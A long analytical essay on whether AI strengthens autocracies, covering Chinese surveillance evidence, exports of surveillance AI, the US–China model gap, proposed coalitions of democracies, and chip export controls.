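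Surveillance was less useful to Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh. Her government had invested in intercepting phone calls, and it cut off the internet during student-led protests in July 2024. Reuters later reported that her generals had decided not to open fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. She fled the country on 5 August. Even a government that can identify every protester depends on people to stop them. But Bangladesh had nothing like China's network of cameras, so her fall is weak evidence of what the best surveillance available can do.

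### What rulers fail to learn

People who expect punishment hide their opinions, so a ruler who frightens everyone may not know how unpopular he is. Xu thinks digital surveillance eases this problem, because people's messages and movements can reveal what they would not tell an official. But Xu accepts that preventive arrests could make people hide more of their opinions in the long run, and that governments therefore have a reason to keep much of their repression out of sight.

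The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could leave autocrats even worse informed about their own policies. Democratic leaders often learn from elections and a free press that a policy is failing. An autocrat hears much less of this criticism and may hope that machine learning will make up for it. But the data come from citizens and officials who have already changed their behaviour to please him. A model trained on these data could produce predictions that look objective but repeat his own assumptions. If he acts on those predictions, people adjust again, and the next set of data is even more misleading.

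China's censorship rules could make AI less useful for finding out what citizens think of the government. Developers must exclude any source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or undesirable, which in China includes much political criticism. If an official used the resulting model to find out whether people were happy with the party, the answer would be based on data that lacked many of their complaints. The police can avoid some of this problem by analysing private messages, but people who know that the police read their messages may be careful there too.

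The objection is strongest for broad questions, such as whether the public will tolerate another year of lockdowns. It is much weaker for finding a named person in a crowd, because the arresting officers soon learn whether the system identified the right person. An autocrat could therefore be very good at catching opponents without understanding why so many people oppose him.

Badly informed rulers do not necessarily lose power, even when bad information makes them more dangerous to their subjects. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise China rapidly, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people but did not bring Mao down.

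### Similar systems in democracies

Democratic governments use many of the same methods. Sania and colleagues compared the IJOP and Sfera with four systems from democracies: Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its present state, looking for features that helped with practices such as pre-emptive repression or the weakening of oversight. They expected those features to vary significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division.

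The American and Chinese systems both connect separate databases. In the United States, Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities and link to state and national police records. Officers must give a reason for each search, but the reasons are often so vague that an audit cannot detect misuse. The researchers concluded that these harms do not depend on highly capable models. The crude detention rules in Xinjiang are probably the best example.

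Lavender was used in war rather than to govern citizens, but it is relevant to the argument about human enforcers. The Israeli military said that analysts checked each target against international law. According to investigative reports, analysts sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target, just long enough to confirm that the person was male, even though the system had an error rate of about 10%. If people approve whatever a computer recommends, human conscience might stop restraining a government well before machines can replace its soldiers.

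The comparison is less informative about whether democracy makes a difference. Six cases are too few to measure how common the problems are, and they were chosen partly because enough public material existed in English. The comparison also covers only features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. Such safeguards do seem to matter. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's fraud detector, after audits had found bias. Outside experts also evaluated the British vans. Oversight of the IJOP and Sfera is much harder to see. The kind of government may therefore have less effect on how officials design a system than on whether anyone can make them stop using it.

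### American companies in China

The Associated Press (2025), in *Silicon Valley enabled brutal mass detention and surveillance in China*, used leaked emails, confidential documents and procurement records to argue that American technology companies had played a much larger part in building China's surveillance system than people knew. In 2009, for example, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor on designs for police systems under the Golden Shield Project. The agency reported that a Chinese company that had sold IBM's analysis software later copied it and used it as the basis for a predictive policing platform in Xinjiang. IBM said it knew of no current abuse of its older systems. The companies that responded to the agency said they had followed the law and American export controls.

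Both sides of the debate about a coalition can use this history. It suggests that stricter controls might once have slowed the Chinese police, and that companies in democracies will sell repressive tools when the law allows. The opportunity has largely passed for facial recognition. When Beraja and colleagues checked the US government's ranking of facial-recognition accuracy, Chinese companies held the top four places.

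### From facial recognition to powerful AI

None of these studies measures how long regimes survive. The same party governed every Chinese county throughout, so researchers could compare only unrest and arrests. Reducing unrest may extend a regime's life only slightly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regime has a 5% chance of collapse each year and that popular uprisings account for a fifth of that. If surveillance reduced the danger from uprisings by a quarter, the yearly chance of collapse would fall to 4.75%, and the regime's average life would rise from 20 years to about 21. Ending uprisings altogether would raise it to 25.

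Xu suggests that surveillance might also make a coup less likely, because a government that arrests organisers early has less need to send soldiers against crowds and can rely less on its army. Xu left this for future research.

More capable AI could have much larger effects than the existing data suggest. According to Ryan and colleagues, China collects far more information than its police can combine and act on. A camera can recognise a face, but different departments still have to share the result and decide what to do. Millions of AI agents could take over much of that work. If a shortage of analysts is what limits repression now, ending that shortage might produce a sudden change that studies of police purchases before 2020 would not have predicted.

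The same studies contain almost no evidence about armed enforcement by machines. People made every arrest in Xu's data and guarded the camps in Xinjiang. Amodei's strongest claim is that machines would carry out orders that people refuse, but no autocracy has yet tried to use machines to put down a mass protest.

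## Whether an autocracy ahead in AI would spread repression abroad

An autocracy with advanced AI might conquer or threaten other countries, sell surveillance tools to other rulers, or supply AI that foreign governments come to depend on. Only conquest clearly requires a large lead. China already sells surveillance tools although it trails the United States in AI overall, and it could win foreign customers with cheap models slightly worse than the best.

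### Military domination

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This feedback is why he thinks a small lead could become decisive. If two countries follow the same path six months apart, and AI's capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, then after 23 months the leader is about seven times as capable, although the follower is still only six months behind.

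Doublings cannot keep getting shorter, because experiments and training runs take time and chips. Followers also copy the leader. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories keep up partly through distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and training their own models on them. If China led, its rivals could try the same thing unless it kept its best models private, as a government planning a conquest probably would.

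Even a very large lead in AI might not allow conquest if the victim could threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Amodei is not sure this threat would still work. He suggests that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches.

To be safe from retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy practically every submarine at once. If a country had five at sea and the attacker had an independent 90% chance of destroying each, at least one would survive 41% of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The chances would probably not be independent, however, because a new method of finding submarines might work on all of them or none. The attacker would still have to risk its own cities on a method it could not fully test beforehand. Smaller nuclear powers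 have less of this protection. Britain, for example, normally has only one armed submarine on patrol. Most democracies have no nuclear weapons of their own.

Amodei also imagines a takeover that uses only surveillance and propaganda, with no obvious moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. This would require propaganda far more effective than any government has used so far. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence. That concern is a reason to protect submarines and command systems whoever leads in AI, but it doesn't show how likely conquest is.

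Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei goes straight from a Chinese lead to China being able to "militarily dominate democracies", and gives AI-driven drones as his only example. He lists a dozen things a country could lead in, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and technical education, and different countries might be ahead in each. He would want to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, can overcome the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed in quantity, and will last beyond the next model release. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy, trained units and a way to reach the battlefield.

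Cyberattacks come closest to meeting his conditions, because they need little new hardware. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and chain them together without help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their monthly average in 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same flaws to break into American infrastructure. That would have been a serious advantage, but a country can be hacked extensively without losing its independence.

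Manufacturing would matter less if powerful AI could design robots that built more factories. But somebody would have to build the first factories, and other countries could see the construction. In the meantime, the importance of manufacturing is not very reassuring for democracies, because China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and might do well in a drone war even if its AI were only second-best.

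The nearest historical comparison is probably the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but its monopoly did not keep Communist governments out of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin. However, it had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want to conquer the Soviet Union. A dictator who wanted conquest, and whose weapons could occupy a country as well as destroy it, might gain more from a four-year lead.

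### Selling surveillance tools

The evidence on exports is much better. Beraja, Kao and colleagues, who also studied police purchases in Chinese prefectures, examined this trade in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They searched company websites and news reports for international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, concentrating on facial recognition, and found 1,636 deals. Among the world's 100 largest economies, China made 238 deals with 83 countries and the United States made 211 with 57.

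China exports a lot of everything, so economists compared its sales of surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China was about as likely as any other exporter to sell a given country the other technologies. Relative to that baseline, it was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI. Repression at home may be part of the reason, since Chinese companies that win police contracts become more likely to export.

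China was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, again relative to other technologies. American exports did not show this difference. Countries that received more Chinese aid were not more likely to buy, so aid does not explain China's pattern.

Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI when they faced unrest. If unrest rose by one standard deviation, a country's chance of making a deal with a Chinese supplier that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors were controlled for. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest. In the same years, these governments also bought more Chinese weapons, but they did not receive more Chinese investment in infrastructure. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they faced unrest, and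 sales of American surveillance AI did not rise with unrest. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero.

It is harder to say whether the tools kept anyone in power. Beraja and colleagues divided autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese AI they imported during periods of high unrest. One of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter importers. With so few countries, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in nine.

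Elections also became less fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. The economists do not think the purchases necessarily caused this, because a ruler tightening control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. They found a similar, though less certain, decline where governments had bought American AI. The study therefore cannot fully support Anthropic's claim that China's exports have enabled foreign autocrats to "more effectively stifle dissent".

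China is also not the only supplier. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones. Of the 23 American companies in the data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced restrictions on such exports. If China had sold nothing, many of its customers could probably have bought something similar elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price or with less help in using it.

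If China led in powerful AI, no other supplier would have anything as good. A foreign dictator might then buy a Chinese system that read every message in his country. It might make him safer from his own people, but if it ran in Chinese data centres, his security would depend on Beijing, which could switch it off or offer it to a rival. Repression could still outlast him, since Beijing would presumably replace him with a ruler it preferred.

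### Dependence on Chinese AI

In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the Chinese government gains "significant influence" over countries that rely on Chinese AI, even though that AI is still a few months behind. The models are second-tier but cheap and good enough. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, with older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because its own laboratories use American ones, which they buy under licence, smuggle in or rent abroad.

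Low prices are already a selling point for Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Anthropic does not say what Beijing would do with its influence. Beijing might threaten to cut off a government that sheltered Chinese dissidents. It could also limit what foreign users see, as Alibaba's international service already does with politically sensitive pictures. Foreign governments might also adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese products. A country that wanted its models to refuse questions about organising a protest could borrow the testing rules in China's national standard and write its own list of forbidden questions.

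A customer can avoid some of this dependence by using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. Beijing cannot switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers, although some of the censorship may remain in the model. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from openness, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A government would still need chips to run the model, and chips are much harder to copy than weights.

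American companies could exert the same kind of pressure. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that large technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation. Anthropic, which would compete for customers abroad, recommends "locking in trusted American infrastructure" there to keep Chinese suppliers out. Its argument that dependence on China is worse has to rest on what the Chinese government would ask for. Segal notes that the European Union, India, Japan and others hope to depend less on both the United States and China by developing their own strengths.

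### Whether Beijing would want to

In Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Nathan J. Robinson objects that authoritarianism is an internal trait, since a government can treat its own people terribly without threatening anyone else. He thinks we should ask whether a country is aggressive, and by that standard he considers the United States much more dangerous than China. He points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression in China.

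Repressive governments often pursue their critics across borders. In 2023 the Hong Kong police offered rewards of one million Hong Kong dollars each for eight activists living abroad, over things they had said and done in exile. An autocracy with better AI could find and intimidate many more such people, including people in democracies, without wanting any territory. Robinson is right that repression at home does not prove a desire to conquer, but some repression would spread even if the autocracy never tried to conquer anyone.

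Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that dictators who answer to a civilian elite start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while military rulers and dictators whom nobody can restrain start more. If AI let a ruler govern without the elite who restrain him, as proponents fear, it could make a cautious autocracy more likely to start conflicts. This possible link between domestic repression and foreign aggression supports Amodei's argument, and Robinson's objection does not address it, but nobody has yet seen AI have this effect.

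Scholars disagree about what the Chinese government wants. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) uses Communist Party documents to argue that China has a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then globally. *What Does China Want?* (2025), by David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan, concludes from official speeches and newspapers that China's leaders care mainly about stability at home and a fairly fixed set of territorial claims. Those claims include Taiwan, a democracy of more than 23 million people, so repression might spread there by force even if this more reassuring account is right.

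Jessica Chen Weiss took a position between these in her essay *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019). She argued that China wants a world in which its own political system is safe, and that helping other autocrats contributes to this, but that it is not trying to make other countries copy its system. The export data fit this account fairly well. China sells to rulers under pressure but also to democracies, and Beraja and colleagues could not test whether Beijing subsidises sales to autocrats as part of its foreign policy. Ordinary commercial motives could produce much of the same pattern.

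All of these scholars were studying a China that the United States and its allies could resist. A government that now wants only safety might want more if powerful AI made conquest easy, and we could not tell from its current speeches whether it would.

### How close China is

China is probably about three months behind in general-purpose models that the public can use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

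This kind of figure grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so a Chinese company offered that level of ability after a delay of about 52 days.

The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* that October. Across all abilities, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months.

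A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. In a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of Firefox on its own, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better predict how it will handle new tasks.

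None of these figures includes unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and if Chinese companies keep more of their best work secret, public comparisons will become less informative. A short lag may also be a poor guide to whether China could take the lead. If distillation explains much of China's progress, as Anthropic believes, Chinese laboratories could stay close behind for years but be unable to overtake, because they would have no better model to copy once they caught up.

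The number of copies of an AI model that a country can run may matter as much as the model's quality. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If the two countries had equally good models and the number of copies depended only on those shares, the United States could run 100 million of Amodei's geniuses while China ran about 14 million. The real ratio is less extreme because Chinese companies rent computing power in other countries.

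Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead. The comparison fits computing power better than it fits drones, where China's factories give it a real advantage.

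The American lead also belongs mainly to private companies, which may not let their government use their models as it likes. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of the company's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, even while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. China has spent a decade on a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to move commercial technology to its army quickly. An army might gain more from a slightly worse model it can use freely than from a better one that comes with conditions.

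## How a coalition of democracies is supposed to prevent it

The coalition would use its control of the chip supply to gain a lead in powerful AI, then use that lead to defend its members and bargain with everyone else. Amodei has published two versions of this plan. Bengio and Aschenbrenner also proposed coalitions of democracies, but with different ideas about who should build the AI and what it should be for. Governments have seriously tried only one part of these plans, export controls on chips.

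### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, build more capable models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. This would give the coalition a clear, though perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI. It would use that advantage to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy.

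As more countries accepted, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Amodei hoped that they would eventually be better off taking the same bargain, giving up competition with the democracies to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. The result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

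Amodei compared the carrot to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme in which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. The programme helped bring about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors still check that countries keep such promises. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used heavy water from the United States. AI may be even harder to share safely, because a model that helps a health ministry plan vaccinations can also help the police read people's messages. The coalition could keep the models in its own data centres and sell access to them, so it could watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But its customers would then depend on the coalition much as Anthropic fears they will depend on China.

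In the 2024 plan, Amodei also expected democracies to use their better AI to reach people inside autocracies, by countering official propaganda and offering information and AI services that censors would lack the technology to block. He pointed to Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 2000 and has written about how activists can break a dictator's psychological hold on people. An AI with Popović's skills on every phone might give dissidents everywhere an advantage.

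This idea could answer Amodei's later worry that people living under an autocracy would have no powerful AI of their own, but someone would have to get the AI to them. When the Iranian government cut off the internet during mass protests in January 2026, some Iranians still sent out videos through smuggled terminals for Starlink, an American satellite service. The authorities jammed the signals and hunted for the dishes. Outside help let the world see some of the crackdown, which killed thousands of people, but did not stop it.

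Amodei took the word "entente" from a paper that he said the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, was about to publish. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also credits RAND with the name. No RAND paper by that name seems to have appeared, and RAND's researchers have since explored other approaches. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, set out six model strategies to help Americans think about the choice. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and say their strategy is not a plan for winning the race.

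### The June 2026 plan

In June 2026 Amodei expanded the strategy into a programme with six goals. Members would share chips and chip-making machines freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, so that companies could meet compatible standards, and their intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists trying to build biological weapons with AI. They would spread the economic benefits, for example by approving new drugs under common rules. They would defend one another and together produce enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power. They would coordinate their responses to unemployment, since an economic crisis in one country can spread to others. Finally, every member would have to reject AI-powered repression.

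The last goal is the biggest change. Under the 2024 plan, countries could earn the benefits by supporting the coalition's strategy. Under the new plan, they would also have to accept limits on what they did at home, similar to the safeguards Amodei recommends for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less similar countries willing to meet its standards. Those standards would not necessarily include free elections, so an autocracy could in principle join if it gave up the most repressive uses of AI. The military language is also milder, with "mutual defense" in place of superiority, though Amodei still wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.

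Amodei writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This is hard to reconcile with a rule about how members treat their citizens. Somebody would have to check whether a government was complying, and surveillance software is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. Amodei does not explain who would inspect members or decide whether one had broken the rule.

The European Union examined Hungary's democracy before admitting the country in 2004, but it struggled to respond when Viktor Orbán's government weakened the courts and the press after 2010. An AI coalition might have more influence over its members after they joined, because they would need new chips every few years and the other members could withhold them.

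The condition also makes the offer less attractive to the rulers it is meant to influence. Medicines and economic growth would mostly benefit a dictator's subjects, while he would give up tools that might keep him in power for life. He also might not trust the coalition to leave him alone afterwards. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

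The offer might still work on the people around the ruler. Caplan thought Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people in other countries lived better. If coalition members were curing diseases and their economies were growing at 10% a year, generals and ministers outside the coalition might decide that they were giving up too much by keeping their leader. This would work only if officials could still remove the ruler, which AI might prevent.

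### Two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic set out its hopes for the lead by describing two possible versions of 2028. In the better one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to copy American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has no comparable model until 2029 or 2030.

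Anthropic expects the advantages to reinforce each other. A large lead makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners, new partners buy more American AI, and the growing coalition sets the rules for the technology. The lead also deters attacks and gives Washington something to bargain with when it wants Beijing's cooperation on AI safety or trade. In this scenario, all the leading laboratories are American, and the other democracies mostly supply chips and equipment and buy AI. The coalition therefore resembles an American lead with allied support more than a project its members run together.

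In the worse scenario, the United States fails to close the gaps in its controls, or loosens them, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and its military hackers get into critical systems in most countries. The democracies gain no security advantage from having invented the technology. All this happens in the detailed scenario while America still has a narrow lead, though Anthropic's short introduction to the paper also warns of China "even overtaking America".

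By that standard, the world at the end of 2026 looks more like the worse scenario. By Raschka's figures, the best downloadable Chinese model is about three months behind the best American models on the market. The real gap may be wider, because American companies use their newest models internally before they sell them. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on newly published Anthropic figures, an internal model from September scored 181.8 on the company's index of general ability. In early December, Anthropic's best released model was still Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. If Chinese companies have no better unreleased models of their own, counting internal models adds two months or more to the American lead, which is still well short of Anthropic's target.

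### What a lead would delay

In a war, each side's AI has to compete with the other's, so a lead offers some protection for as long as it lasts. But a government repressing its citizens needs only a model good enough to control them, because most of them have no powerful AI of their own. If the coalition built such a model in 2028, an autocracy two years behind would have one in 2030, so the lead would delay permanent repression by two years.

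Amodei hoped that the coalition could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Its lead might widen if AI speeds up AI research, and isolated autocracies might accept the bargain before they caught up. The coalition might also keep an autocracy so short of chips that it could not run enough copies of a model to watch everyone.

That last possibility would require a very severe shortage of computing power. If one copy of a powerful model could keep track of a thousand people, China would need 1.4 million copies to cover its whole population. On its recent share of computing power, China could run 14 million copies to America's 100 million, which is still ten times as many as it would need. Chip controls might therefore leave China far too weak to conquer anyone but with plenty of computing power for its police.

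The controls are therefore better suited to defending democracies than to the more ambitious aim of limiting repression inside China. To achieve that, the coalition would have to persuade the Chinese leadership to accept its terms, or give ordinary Chinese people access to powerful AI.

### Bengio's network and Aschenbrenner's project

In Bengio's 2023 plan, laboratories in several democracies would prepare defences against rogue AI and against anyone who used AI to seize power. He did not want to bargain from a position of dominance. He wanted several laboratories so that if one lost control of a system, or one of the host countries stopped being a democracy, the others would have comparable AI with which to respond.

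Whether a network is safer than a single project depends on how easy it is to defend against AI. Suppose that each of five countries has an independent 5% chance of turning authoritarian over some period. The chance that at least one does so is about 23%, while the chance that all five do is about one in three million. A single national project carries a 5% chance that an authoritarian government ends up with the best AI and no rival able to match it. The network is much safer if four laboratories can contain the fifth. If attack is much easier than defence, one laboratory in the wrong hands could be enough to impose permanent repression, and having five laboratories raises the chance of that from 5% to about 23%.

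Aschenbrenner wanted to concentrate the work instead. In *Situational Awareness* he predicted that the American government would bring the leading companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working at a secure site. Close allies would join the project, including Britain because Google DeepMind is based in London, and Japan and South Korea because of their part in making chips. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb.

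Under Aschenbrenner's plan, a wider group of countries, some of them autocracies, would receive AI's peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would agree not to build superintelligence and accept restrictions on dangerous uses of AI. They would not have to reform at home. A dictator could accept this offer more easily than Amodei's, because he could go on repressing his people with whatever AI he was allowed to keep.

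The Quebec Agreement is a discouraging precedent for America's allies. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, and the British had to build a bomb by themselves. Allies who gave their researchers and chip-making machines to an American project would be relying on later presidents and Congresses to keep sharing the results.

### The chip controls so far

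The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the policy has often changed direction. In December 2025, for example, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. The H200 was far better than the chips Chinese companies could make in quantity.

Until recently, the law covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese company that could not import American chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. Anthropic's May paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their main models this way in Southeast Asia.

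A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping the hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced American chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule also covers data centres that serve companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

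The rule counts computing power as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, which is very few for a company training a leading model.

The rule also shows how far American policy is from Amodei's coalition, whose members would share chips freely. It requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because chips might reach China from there, but it exempts qualifying American buyers in those countries. It formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from the last days of the Biden administration to sort all countries into tiers with different access to chips. The tiers resembled the graded membership Amodei has in mind. The Trump administration had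 already declined to enforce them, amid protests from industry and America's partners and allies.

Chinese laboratories have also obtained chips illegally. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites American officials and news reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips it could not legally buy. Both cases show that the controls can be evaded, but they also suggest that Chinese companies cannot get the chips they need at home.

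People at Chinese AI companies have mostly agreed that a shortage of chips is holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company had never been short of money but that the embargo on advanced chips held it back. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance that any Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies could devote enormous computing power to research, while his team needed most of its chips to serve customers. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win government support, but Lin's explanation is specific and does not depend on Anthropic's claims.

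Some critics argue that the controls will push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on one long before 2022, with limited results. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output of processing power, already a tiny share of Nvidia's, will fall to half that share in 2027. That forecast covers only the near future, so it does not show that the controls would hold back a dictatorship that aims to last for centuries and can wait.

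China can also withhold supplies from the coalition. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of rare earths, then suspended the plan for a year after a trade truce with the United States. To secure its whole supply chain, the coalition would need other sources of these materials, and new mines and refineries take years to build.

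### Chips or better methods

Anthropic's May paper credited most past gains in AI to compute. But in December, according to 机器之心, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that improvements in algorithms, the methods developers use to train models, had dominated the growth in capability over the past few years. He was discussing how companies might agree to limit the pace of AI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thought a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

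A smuggler could obtain enough chips to reach this number. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically get around 40% of that. At that rate, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. If each chip cost about $40,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000. So if the charges in the Supermicro case are true, one smuggling operation may have moved enough hardware to train a frontier model.

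Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need chips to test new methods and generate training data before the final training run, and more chips afterwards for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Anthropic had similarly argued in May that better algorithms are a product of compute, not a substitute for it. A country short of chips could complete the final run but would discover fewer improvements to use in it. The two statements also cover different periods, since the May paper looked back over more than a decade.

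Some algorithmic improvements may be of little use to a laboratory with few chips. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help more as training runs get larger. In his hypothetical example, a method makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might test such a method and wrongly conclude that it was hardly worth using.

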